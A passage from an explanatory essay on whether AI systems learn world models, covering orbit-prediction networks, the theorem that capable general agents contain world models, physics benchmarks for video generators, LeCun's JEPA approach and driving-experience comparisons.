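The obvious fix is to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers instead of tokens, but Vafa's team had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and his colleagues think this is because small errors build up when a network continues an orbit from its own predictions, until the predicted planet crashes into the sun or flies off into space. Adding random noise to the past positions during training teaches the network to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every dataset size they tried.

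The last change was to the network's memory. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give the next position r of a planet approximately as

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² · GM · r(t) / |r(t)|³,

where M is the mass of the star. The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term bends it towards the star. Two positions are therefore enough, provided that the network can compute something like the last term. With many positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

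Both things happened. The researchers used linear probes to look for forces and for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, and obtained these values of R²:

| Positions in memory | Ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The change between these extremes was gradual. The long memory also gave more accurate predictions, which the researchers attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise.

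This striking result leaves the original question partly open. Liu's team did not change the internal forces to see whether the predictions changed accordingly, as researchers had done with Othello-GPT. They also did not repeat the inductive bias probe or fine-tune their network to output forces, so we don't know whether the short-memory network would do better on the tasks the original one failed.

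Their orbits were also simpler because every star had the same mass, so the network could store the strength of the star's pull in its weights. In the original data, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest. When a star's mass is unknown, two positions of the planet aren't enough to work out how strongly the star pulls, because it takes a third to show how far the path has bent.

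### Is the transformer to blame?

The transformer architecture may make a network less likely to represent forces or the physical state, but it doesn't rule this out. The transformer did worst on the lily pads, and the networks that did better all carry a summary of the past from one step to the next. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) also notes that a transformer maintains no internal representation that corresponds explicitly to the physical state. But every design had trouble with Othello, and Liu's transformer represented forces almost perfectly.

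The training task better explains why the network did not learn Newton's law. If every planet in the training data moves on an ellipse, Kepler's description and Newton's law predict the same positions, so training does not favour Newton's. Their predictions differ only in cases that the data leave out, such as a planet that passes close to a second star. Liu and his colleagues speculate that a network that uses forces would cope with unfamiliar cases and one that uses ellipses would not, but they did not test this. Vafa told MIT that his team had asked only whether AI models have made the leap from prediction to world models so far, not whether they can.

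The repairs raise another problem, because a designer who supplies the right bias may also supply part of the answer. Smooth space and noisy measurements don't raise this problem, since they apply to almost any moving object. But limiting the network's memory to two positions builds in the idea that an object's position and velocity are enough to determine its future, which is a large part of Newtonian mechanics. A designer who didn't already know this would have had no reason to choose the short memory, because the long one predicted better.

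The network still had to learn from the data how the force depends on distance. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and others that built in more. Its network was given Newton's laws of motion and recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data. Human scientists also rely on assumptions. But when nobody knows the law, someone still has to choose the assumptions, and these experiments suggest that accurate prediction is a poor guide to that choice.

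### Looking for unknown laws

A general language model can choose its own assumptions. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) contains 22 simulated worlds with invented physics, such as forces that change over time or come from invisible particles. The model places test particles in a world, receives slightly noisy records of their paths and proposes laws. Software fits the constants in those laws. Finally, the model submits a written explanation and a program that predicts new paths, and it passes only if both are good.

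The best of 11 models passed about half of the worlds. The models consistently failed when they had to infer something hidden, such as an unseen type of particle or an extra dimension. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, and it gained less from additional experiments, so larger models can also predict well without the right explanation. Still, the best model did far better than the results of o3, Claude and Gemini a year earlier would suggest. The later models could run experiments and were told in the prompt that they were looking for a physical law.

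In October, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that hint in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*. They put 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and let them explore for up to 100 turns. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one physical law was different from ours, but the researchers didn't tell the models this or ask them to look for it. To count as a discovery, a report had to state the law correctly and support all its claims with experiments. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of runs and the others in none. When the researchers gave Astra a clue and explicitly asked it to find a law, its rate rose to 28.6%. The percentages fit three runs per altered scene, which would mean 7 and 12 successes in 42 runs, so the improvement could be luck.

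Astra's lead over the other models depends heavily on the second requirement, the check on evidence. Claude Opus 5 stated the right law in 16.7% of runs, almost as often as Astra (19.0%), but none of its reports passed that check. The judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the result would be more convincing if people had checked its verdicts.

Astra's main difficulty was finding the complete law. Its reports were nearly always well supported but often covered only part of it. In one scene, it showed that the red balls it had tested attracted each other, but not how the attraction depended on distance. Allowing Astra 500 turns did not help, because it usually stopped after about 40. Other models missed the anomaly itself. In another scene, a red ball unexpectedly began to move while Astra was holding a blue one. Astra postponed its planned test to find out why, whereas Gemini 3.7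 Flash saw a similar movement and continued with its plan.

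## A proof that capable general agents contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to actions. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained, so it can address whether a better network could do without a world model, which tests on particular networks cannot settle. The result opposes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep looking and reacting.

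The "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often credit with the same conclusion, shows only that the best controller of a system can follow a fixed rule. That rule could be "always do the same thing", which requires no model of the system.

### What the agent has to be able to do

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the full state and can reach any state from any other.

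The key game breaks the last condition, because a player who has picked up the key can never be without it again. Suppose the player can put the key down and come back from the exit, and that the door locks itself each time. To add chance, suppose also that the lock sticks, so walking into the door with the key works only 80% of the time.

A goal is a series of sub-goals in a fixed order, such as "fetch the key, reach the exit, return to the start". It may also offer several such series, any one of which will do. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest series, so a goal of depth three may take thirty moves. The agent π chooses each action from the goal and everything that has happened so far, without any randomness. The theorem's premise is that for every goal ψ of depth n or less,

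P(π achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) · (the best possible agent's probability of achieving ψ).

The failure rate δ is relative to the best agent's success rate. If the best agent achieves a goal only half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to achieve it at least 45% of the time.

### The bound

Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

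|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ √[ 2P(s′ | s, a)(1 − P(s′ | s, a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For the sticking lock, P is 0.8. With δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the error is at most √(0.32 / 45), or about 0.084. With n = 201, it is at most √(0.32 / 180), or about 0.042. Even a very unreliable agent yields an accurate model if its goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9 and n = 1,801, the error is again at most about 0.042.

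If P is 0 or 1, the bound is zero, so in a world without chance, like the games of ARC-AGI-3, an agent that met the premise would contain an exact model. For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. Suppose the key slips from the player's hand once in a thousand attempts. With n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the error can reach 0.0033, more than three times the probability of a slip. The agent can therefore treat the slip as impossible and still meet the premise, much as KataGo could misjudge rings and still win ordinary games.

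### The point where the agent switches

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals that exclude each other:

- Move left first, then try the door ten times and get through **at most** k times.
- Move right first, then try the door ten times and get through **more than** k times.

The first move has no effect on the lock, but it reveals which goal the agent has chosen. These goals have a depth of 21, one for the first move and two for each attempt. If the lock works 80% of the time, the best possible chances are:

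| k | At most k | More than k |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32% | 68% |
| 8 | 62% | 38% |
| 9 | 89% | 11% |

An ideal agent moves right for every k up to 7 and left from 8 onwards. An observer who sees only these first moves can divide 8 by 10 and conclude that the lock works about 80% of the time. With more attempts, the switching point gives a finer estimate.

Failures make the switching point less exact but don't move it far. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse goal if its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. At k = 7 the agent still has to move right, because 32 is less than half of 68. At k = 8 it may move either way, and at k = 9 it has to move left, so the observer's estimate is 0.8 or 0.9.

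### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could recover a world model from such agents. A player who stands beside the door with the key and wants to be in the doorway next should walk into the door whether the lock works 80% of the time or 5%. The player has to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to succeed. For longer goals, the player has to compare the odds of different plans, so a ranking of actions is no longer enough. The Manhattan networks were not agents with goals, but they similarly predicted nearly every next turn correctly despite having an incoherent map.

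### A test with 20 states

The researchers tried a simpler version of the procedure on a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps and measured the average error of the models they extracted:

| Goal depth setting | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
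| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure worked anyway, which suggests that good average performance can be enough.

However, each agent had built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, not that an agent designed without one will acquire it. The remaining errors seem to come from the agents' models rather than the procedure. The world has 100 state-action pairs, so 10,000 steps allow about 100 tries of each, and an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

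### Changed conditions and causal knowledge

The 2025 theorem is about new goals in a fixed environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers changes to the environment itself, and proves that an agent that adapts to enough of them must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of which variables influence which others, and how.

An example shows why correlations are not enough. Suppose half the patients in a clinic have an infection, and exactly those patients have a fever. The rule "no fever, no infection" is then always right. If every patient takes a drug that only lowers fever, nobody has a fever, but half are still infected, and the rule is wrong about every infected patient. If the drug cures the infection instead, the fever goes too and the rule stays right. A doctor who judges correctly in both cases, knowing only which drug the patients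 took, must know that the infection causes the fever and not the other way round. She could not have learned this from the clinic's old records, because they would look the same whichever caused the other.

In the theorem, σ is a change to the environment that resets or shifts variables without regard to the others, or a random mixture of such changes. U is the payoff, π_σ is the agent's decision rule under σ, and π*_σ is the best one. The premise is that

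E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ for every σ,

where δ is now an amount of payoff. If δ is zero, the agent's decisions determine the causal links and probabilities among all the variables that affect the payoff. For small δ, the error grows in proportion to δ, and weak links may be missing. The proof again looks for switching points, this time by varying the mixture of changes. A few finely balanced environments are exceptions, such as one in which a variable affects the spread of the payoff but never its average.

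Richens and Everitt also restate the known converse, that a causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes. For these problems, robust generalisation and causal knowledge therefore require the same information. If the training data don't determine the direction of a causal link, as with the clinic's records, no training method can guarantee good decisions after every such change.

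The proof makes a strong demand of the agent, which must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, although it may know which change has occurred. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not alter anything its payoff depends on. This assumption fits diagnosing a patient but not treating one. Richens and Everitt expected that later work could drop it. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a follow-up entitled "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation". Mediation means that a decision affects the payoff by changing the environment.

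Together, the two theorems imply that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Transition probabilities describe how today's infections and fevers lead to tomorrow's, but they generally don't show which of two conditions influences the other at a given moment. An agent could therefore meet the 2025 premise perfectly and still misjudge patients on a new drug. The research that Amodei imagines would often require agents to adapt to changed environments.

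### Randomness and hidden states

The 2025 proof applies only to agents that never act at random, which excludes language models as people usually run them. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that do act at random, but only if δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that picks its first move by tossing a coin achieves the earlier two-part goal half the time, whatever the lock does. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser has a δ of at most one half on these goals, yet its choices reveal nothing about the lock. The claim that an agent can fail often and still reveal its model therefore holds only for agents that never act at random.

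Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, or none of it. He calls this somewhat counterintuitive, and his explanation weakens the natural reading of the theorem. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and try it as often as necessary. Only the first choice, between "at most k" and "more than k", requires knowledge. The agent may not notice when it has achieved the goal, because the goal refers to the true state and not to what the agent sees. If goals referred to observations, an ideal agent would not need to know the underlying world. The theorem might also fail if agents were penalised for slowness.

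*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of competence at every goal with a low average failure rate on a set of test goals. This is more realistic, but the guarantee is weaker because part of the permitted error no longer shrinks as the goals get longer. That part is always larger than the average failure rate, so with a 10% failure rate the error bound stays above 0.1. For agents that see only part of the state, Nayebi proves that memory must differ between histories that call for clearly different predictions, provided that the test goals depend on the difference. No such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that the goals never test.

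He also shows that some causal knowledge cannot be derived from transition probabilities. Suppose each of two drugs cures half of all patients. The transition probabilities are the same whether the drugs cure the same half or opposite halves, so a patient cured by the first drug cannot learn from them whether the second would have worked.

### A model that someone can extract and a model that the agent uses

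Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent plans with it. The key game has 50 states and four moves, so there are 50 × 4 × 50 = 10,000 transitions to ask about. A table with the right first move for each transition at a hundred values of k would have a million entries, few enough to store on a phone. With a second table of routes between states, an agent could pass every test that the proof uses, and an observer could extract an accurate model from its answers. But the agent would fail if asked to reach the exit within 12 moves, even though its tables contain enough information to work out how.

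However, no table could cover every goal in the premise because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent that achieved them all would have to compute its choices. The obvious way is to apply a transition function, though the proof does not establish that this is the only way.

Evidence that an agent uses its world model has to come from elsewhere, such as the experiments that edited Othello-GPT's internal board and changed its predictions. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests can be circular, because an agent that responds consistently to edited states must already have a causal model. This is a problem if researchers assume the consistency, but they measured it in Othello-GPT. Extracting a model from an agent's choices can also miss one that exists. An agent that understands its environment but plans badly will fail at many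 goals, so its choices will reveal less than a probe might find.

People who cite the theorem tend to overlook the distinction between explicit and implicit models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites it as proof that general agents need world models, to support training language models explicitly to predict environments. Richens and colleagues themselves think it favours designs with an explicit model, since a capable general agent has to learn a world model anyway. That is a reasonable engineering bet, but the theorem holds for any design and is equally compatible with an implicit model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, allows for both.

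### Competence first, and then data

Researchers must establish that a particular system is broadly competent before they can use the theorem to show that it has a world model. Winning a game in ARC-AGI-3 isn't enough, because it shows only that a model can reach the goal of each level, not the thousands of other goals that someone might set in the same game. The theorem is more useful in reverse. If an agent's model of its environment is badly wrong, there must be goals within the environment at which it does much worse than the best possible agent. Researchers can therefore test the complaint that AI systems lack world models by treating it as a prediction about performance. The critics are right that the country of geniuses would need world models, at least in environments that resemble the theorem's, but it doesn't follow that present training methods fail to produce them.

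The proof also sets no limit on how much experience an agent needs, because it starts with an agent that has finished learning. Richens and colleagues infer that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. If the agent can't learn that model in advance, it has to learn while it works, at whatever speed the world responds. In their 20-state world, reaching an average error of 0.03 took about a hundred tries of each action in each state. A laboratory that ran one try a week would need almost two years to run a hundred in a row. An agent with good abstractions would need far fewer tries, but the theorem treats every state separately and gives no estimate of how many fewer.

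## Physics in video models

An agent that has to try everything itself learns slowly. It could learn much of what it needs beforehand from videos of objects falling, rolling, spilling and breaking, and companies now train video generators on enormous collections of these videos. When OpenAI introduced its generator Sora in 2024, it described such models as world simulators. If that is right, a network trained only to produce videos forms a world model, much as Othello-GPT formed a representation of the board.

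### Balls that drift towards familiar speeds

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained their own video generators on simulated videos of coloured balls. They used diffusion models, the usual design for video, which produce a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In the simplest scenario, a ball moves at constant speed. In the others, two balls collide without losing energy, or a ball flies off horizontally and falls. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and had to generate the rest.

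The researchers used between 30,000 and 3 million training videos, and models with 22 million to 310 million weights. For the ball at constant speed, the largest model, trained on the most data, had an average speed error of 0.012 inside the training range. The measuring software alone accounts for 0.010, so the model's predictions were nearly perfect. When the ball's speed or size lay outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data did not reliably help. As the training set grew a hundredfold, the medium-sized model's error outside the range fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. A larger model, with 456 million weights, did no better.

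To find out what the models do instead of applying the law, the researchers removed the middle speeds from the training data. One model was trained only on balls with speeds of 1 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4. Given a ball of medium speed, it tended to generate video in which the ball sped up or slowed down towards one of those ranges. When the gap was narrower, the ball's speed usually stayed constant. Similarly, in collisions, the models handled an unfamiliar pair of speeds if pairs from the training data surrounded it, but made large errors if it lay beyond all of them.

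Other tests suggest that the models copy the nearest training example. A model that had seen only fast balls, moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. To find out which attributes determine the nearest example, Kang and colleagues trained models on, for instance, red balls and blue squares, then showed them a blue ball, which turned into a square. In 1,400 such tests, the object always kept its colour and changed its shape. Comparing the attributes in pairs showed that the models were most likely to preserve colour, followed by size, speed and then shape. The researchers suggest that this is why commercial generators often fail to preserve shapes.

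Models did much better on new combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues built scenes from eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, with four kinds in each scene. This allows 70 combinations, of which they kept ten for testing. People judged 67% of the videos of these new combinations physically implausible when the model had trained on six combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The amount of data also grew, because each combination came with 100,000 videos, but variety is the likelier cause of the improvement, since even the model trained on six combinations went wrong only 3% of the time on the combinations it had trained on.

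As with the four-letter strings in Zhao's study, the training data were too narrow to rule out a shortcut. Because the videos included no slow balls, the rule "speeds stay close to those seen before" fit them as well as the law of inertia did. Commercial generators are trained on videos of objects moving at nearly every everyday speed, so Kang's results are weak evidence about how often those generators will go wrong.

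### Real dominoes and a rubber duck

Researchers can test commercial video generators by filming experiments that are unlikely to resemble anything in the training data. Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 such experiments for their Physics-IQ test, including a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle (*Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, 2025). Each generator received a description of the scene and either one frame or up to three seconds of video, and had to produce the next five seconds. The best score was 29.5%, and scores were unrelated to how realistic the videos looked.

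The researchers filmed every experiment twice. The 100% mark means that a generator's video matches the first recording as closely as the second does, not that the generator performs as well as a human.

In June 2026, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, published an audit of the test. They found that 69 of the 198 descriptions were unclear. One, for example, did not indicate how fast a tennis ball was rolling towards a duck, so nobody could have predicted what would happen. Another 59 recordings, some of them with unclear descriptions too, contained movements that had nothing to do with the experiment. The corrected test scores each video as

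S = ¼ · [min(1, r₀/v₀) + min(1, v₁/r₁) + min(1, v₂/r₂) + min(1, v₃/r₃)].

The value v₁ measures how well the movement in the generated video overlaps with the real movement in location, v₂ in location and time, and v₃ in location and amount. The value v₀ is the average squared difference between the pixels of the two videos. Each r is the same measurement between the two real recordings. If the generated movement overlaps with the real movement by 30%, and the movements in the two real recordings overlap by 60%, that term is 30/60 = 0.5.

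These are some of the scores by the autumn of 2026 for systems that start from one frame and get one attempt:

| System | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 26.5 |
| Wan2.2-14B | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 42.7 |
| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 |
| FLUX 3 | 51.1 |
| Wan2.2-14B with K2V | 55.0 |

The developers measured the 55.0 themselves. Most of the rise since 2025 is probably real, because the old and new formulas give totals that differ by less than two points for every model listed in *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026).

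A low score can have causes other than bad physics. With the original descriptions, Sora 2 scored 40.6 in October 2025 and 15.7 in April 2026. Rädsch and colleagues had only one run from October, but repeated runs in April differed by about a point, so random variation can't explain the fall. Sora 2 scored low partly because it moved the camera, which counts as movement everywhere in the picture. Descriptions that explicitly required a fixed camera raised its score to 26.5. The test also penalises a video that shows a different but equally possible outcome.

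*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring whether a video obeys a physical law instead of comparing it to a recording. For example, a ball thrown at 45° with speed u reaches a height of H = u²/4g and lands at a distance of R = u²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. H/R should therefore be ¼ at any speed, which software can check by measuring both distances in pixels. Other tasks involve pendulums, reflections, melting ice and magnets. The best of eight generators scored 57.76 out of 100 over 40 tasks, though a video can earn up to 15 points with no correct physics if its objects persist and move smoothly. FLUX 3 and Odyssey 3 were not among the eight.

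Neither test has a human score, because people can't produce videos from their heads. People can answer questions about videos, though, and Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* lists human results for three tests of this kind. One is MVPBench, which pairs nearly identical videos that require opposite answers to the same question. When Meta introduced it in 2025, people scored 92.9% and the best open model scored 40.2%, while random guessing would score 25%. Newer models still do worse on physics than on recognising objects. Gao and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in videos and 64.6% of questions about the physics.

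### A language model plans the fall

The highest score in the table comes from a system in which the video generator does little of the physical reasoning. *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026) gives the first frame to a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which reasons in words about the next five seconds and picks the important moments. An image editor draws those moments, and the video generator, Wan2.2, fills in the movement between them. This raised Wan2.2's score from 32.2 to 55.0 without further training.

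Some of the gain comes from routine corrections to the video. On the videos from the central camera, the score drops by about four points if the software no longer holds motionless scenes still, and by about three without colour correction. Replacing Gemini and its image editor with open-weight models lowers the score by almost 16 points, but O'Mahony and colleagues attribute this more to the editing than to the reasoning. Still, some of the improvement must come from better predictions. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* provides similar evidence, reporting that the same generator scored 36.0 with a plain prompt and 43.6 with an expanded one.

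In one of the remaining errors, the language model classified an obviously unbalanced stack of blocks as stable. In others, its plan was correct, but the generator made a rolling ball curve between two pictures although nothing pushed it. O'Mahony's team also gave a smaller version of Wan2.2 six evenly spaced frames from the real recordings, and it scored only 67.4. A generator can thus lose a third of the points even when it receives the true course of events about once a second, which suggests that a score of 55 understates how often a system predicts the main event correctly.

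When a good prompt helps this much, a convincing video is weak evidence of what the generator itself has learned. As *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, a model may show an apple falling because it has learned the physics or because the prompt mentions falling.

The same doubt applies to the boldest claim on the other side, made in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on Physics-IQ, gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and an instruction for each of dozens of tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. It outlined objects, completed symmetrical patterns and drew routes through mazes. It solved 78% of 5-by-5 mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, its predecessor from months before. Google's service rewrites prompts with a language model, which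 could in principle have found the routes, but the researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone.

Allowing ten attempts makes the model look more reliable than it is. If all the mazes were equally hard, a 14% success rate per attempt would be enough to solve about 78% of them within ten attempts (1 − 0.86¹⁰). But even 14% would be remarkable for a model that had only learned to make videos. The result is also compatible with poor scores on Physics-IQ, because a path through a maze has to stay between the walls but doesn't need the right speed or force.

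### What a child sees in four years

Yann LeCun does not expect language models or pixel-perfect generators to reach human-like intelligence. In Paris in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

In his lectures, LeCun compares the data a child takes in through the eyes with the text used to train a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has received 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A large language model trains on about the same amount, roughly 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 10¹⁴ bytes. That is nearly all public text, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it. In early 2024, LeCun assumed a rate ten times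 as high and a smaller collection of text, and concluded that the child had seen 50 times as much data as the model.

One objection is that bytes are a poor measure of information, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, whereas text is already a summary of what people found worth recording. LeCun replies that redundancy is an advantage, because a learner can only predict one part of its input from another if the two are related. His count also leaves out the abilities that evolution gave children. The comparison doesn't show that today's AI lacks visual data either, since people upload about 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half-hour. If watching were enough, video generators would have overtaken children long ago. LeCun's case therefore depends on his second argument, about how a system should learn from video. He makes the same point about method by comparing AI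 with teenagers, who learn to drive in a few dozen hours.

K2V is some evidence against his verdict on language models, because a language model supplied the physics that the video generator lacked. But that model, Gemini, was trained on images and video as well as text, so its success does not prove that text alone is enough to learn physics.

### Predicting a description of the scene

Suppose a ball balanced on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. A network trained to minimise the squared error of each pixel will predict the average of the two futures, a faint ball on both sides. Diffusion models have largely overcome this problem because they generate one possible future at a time. LeCun also complains that models have to produce every leaf on a tree and every ripple on a pond, though nobody can predict these details and few decisions depend on them. This complaint still applies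 to diffusion models.

His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An "embedding" is a list of numbers that represents an input. Training on video works roughly as follows:

1. An encoder E turns the visible part of a video, x, into a list of numbers, E(x).
2. A predictor P uses E(x), and an action a if there is one, to forecast the encoding of the missing or later part, y.
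3. A second encoder E′ turns the real y into numbers, E′(y).
4. The training software adjusts E and P to reduce the difference |P(E(x), a) − E′(y)|.

The encoding doesn't need to contain enough detail to redraw the picture. If the fluttering of leaves is unpredictable, leaving it out makes the error smaller. But the model could also reduce the error to zero by giving every scene the same encoding, which would make it useless. To prevent this, the video version, V-JEPA, makes E′ a slowly changing average of past versions of E, rather than adjusting it directly to reduce the error.

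In the terms of the key game, JEPA learns φ and T together. But φ should drop whatever doesn't affect the task, and JEPA drops what it can't predict, which is not always the same. It may be impossible to predict which way a tipping glass will fall, but the direction matters to a robot about to catch it. DeepMind's MuZero avoided this mismatch in games. As Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *World Models*, it learned a model that predicts only what matters for planning. It learned what mattered from rewards, which a system that only watches videos doesn't have.

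Most diffusion models, including those in Kang's study, work on a compressed version of the video, so the dispute is also less clear-cut than whether to use pixels. Unlike the representations in models that don't generate pixels, this compressed version has to keep enough detail to restore the picture.

### V-JEPA 2 and AMI Labs

In 2025, Garrido and others at Meta tested the first V-JEPA on IntPhys, a test of surprise borrowed from research on infants. In each pair of videos, one shows something impossible, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. They reported that V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs, while the pixel-predicting model they tried was close to chance (50%). On IntPhys 2, a harder version with more complex scenes, most models scored near 50%, although people found it easy.

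Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a larger version on more than a million hours of internet video, about 60 times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has been awake. One test showed the model videos of people in kitchens and scored its predictions of what they would do a second later. Its top five predictions included the right action about 40% of the time, a relative improvement of 44% over the previous best system.

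For planning, the researchers trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings to forecast how commands change the encoding. A user supplies a picture of the goal. The software tests many sequences of commands on the predictor and picks the one whose predicted encoding is closest to that of the goal. The arm carries out the first command, and the software plans again. In two laboratories absent from the training data, the arm picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%.

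The comparison with a video generator, a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos, supports LeCun's view. Planning each command took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2 and four minutes with Cosmos, and the robot arm never completed the pick-and-place task with Cosmos. However, the tasks were short. Even with V-JEPA 2, the arm needed pictures of intermediate goals to pick something up and put it down elsewhere, and moving the camera could cause errors.

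V-JEPA 2's prediction error can also serve as a measure of how implausible a video is, so software can generate several videos and keep the one with the lowest error. *GEOPHYS* (2026) compares this method with other ways of choosing. Choosing among candidates improves scores on Physics-IQ Verified, where FLUX 3 and Odyssey 3 Pro both reach 54.7 when software uses a reward model or a ranking to pick the best-looking of eight attempts.

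LeCun left Meta to pursue the idea at his own company, AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round. As of autumn 2026, AMI does not appear to have published a world model with measured results. None of its systems appears in the Physics-IQ Verified scores that O'Mahony and colleagues list or in Gao's exam. A pure JEPA could not take either test, because it produces no pictures. The evidence for LeCun's approach therefore still comes mainly from his work with colleagues at Meta.

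### Generated worlds that respond

A video generator that responds to actions has an advantage over JEPA because its predictions are pictures, which people can inspect and any agent that uses a camera can practise in. NVIDIA promotes its Cosmos 3 models on similar grounds as general-purpose backbones for robots and other embodied agents.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, creates a landscape from a written description and lets a user walk through it at 24 frames a second. The model generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action, without pre-programmed terrain or objects, so it has to learn something like T. DeepMind reported that a world stays consistent for a few minutes and that the model can recall what it showed up to about a minute earlier. In the key game, a player who put the key down and explored for a few minutes might return to find it gone.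 DeepMind also acknowledged that users can take only a limited range of actions and that several independent characters in one world are hard to simulate.

Researchers have measured Dreamer 4 more closely because it simulates Minecraft, so they can compare it with the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap asked people to carry out 16 tasks inside the simulation, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. They managed 14, compared with five in the best earlier simulator. The agent that had practised in the simulation then played the real game, where it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games and found a diamond in 0.7%. Finding a diamond can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had done it without practising in the real game.

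The 0.7% is a success for the method and a sign of how quickly small failures add up over a long task. The simulator has two obvious faults. Items the player carries sometimes blur or change, although the game's rules depend on exactly what they are. The model also uses only the last 9.6 seconds, so a player who turns away for longer may find that the landscape has changed when she turns back.

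## Robots and cars in unfamiliar places

Dreamer 4 could practise in its simulator without breaking anything. Cars and household robots have to work in the real world, where an hour of practice takes an hour and mistakes do damage, so sample efficiency matters more for them. Critics usually make this point with LeCun's comparison to a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours.

### Fifty hours of lessons

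Many American states require young learners to do about 50 hours of supervised driving, which is 1,250 miles at an average of 25 miles an hour. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Driving that far at the same speed would take about 11 million hours. Waymo (2026) also reports billions of simulated miles, and two billion would take another 80 million hours.

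The usual reply is that the teenager doesn't start from nothing. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 80,000 hours, and has spent them watching things move, judging distances and guessing what other people will do. The reply makes a large difference to the ratio:

| Waymo's experience | Compared with 50 hours of lessons | Compared with 80,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|
| 271 million miles on the road | 220,000 times as much | 140 times as much |
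| Two billion simulated miles | 1.6 million times as much | 1,000 times as much |

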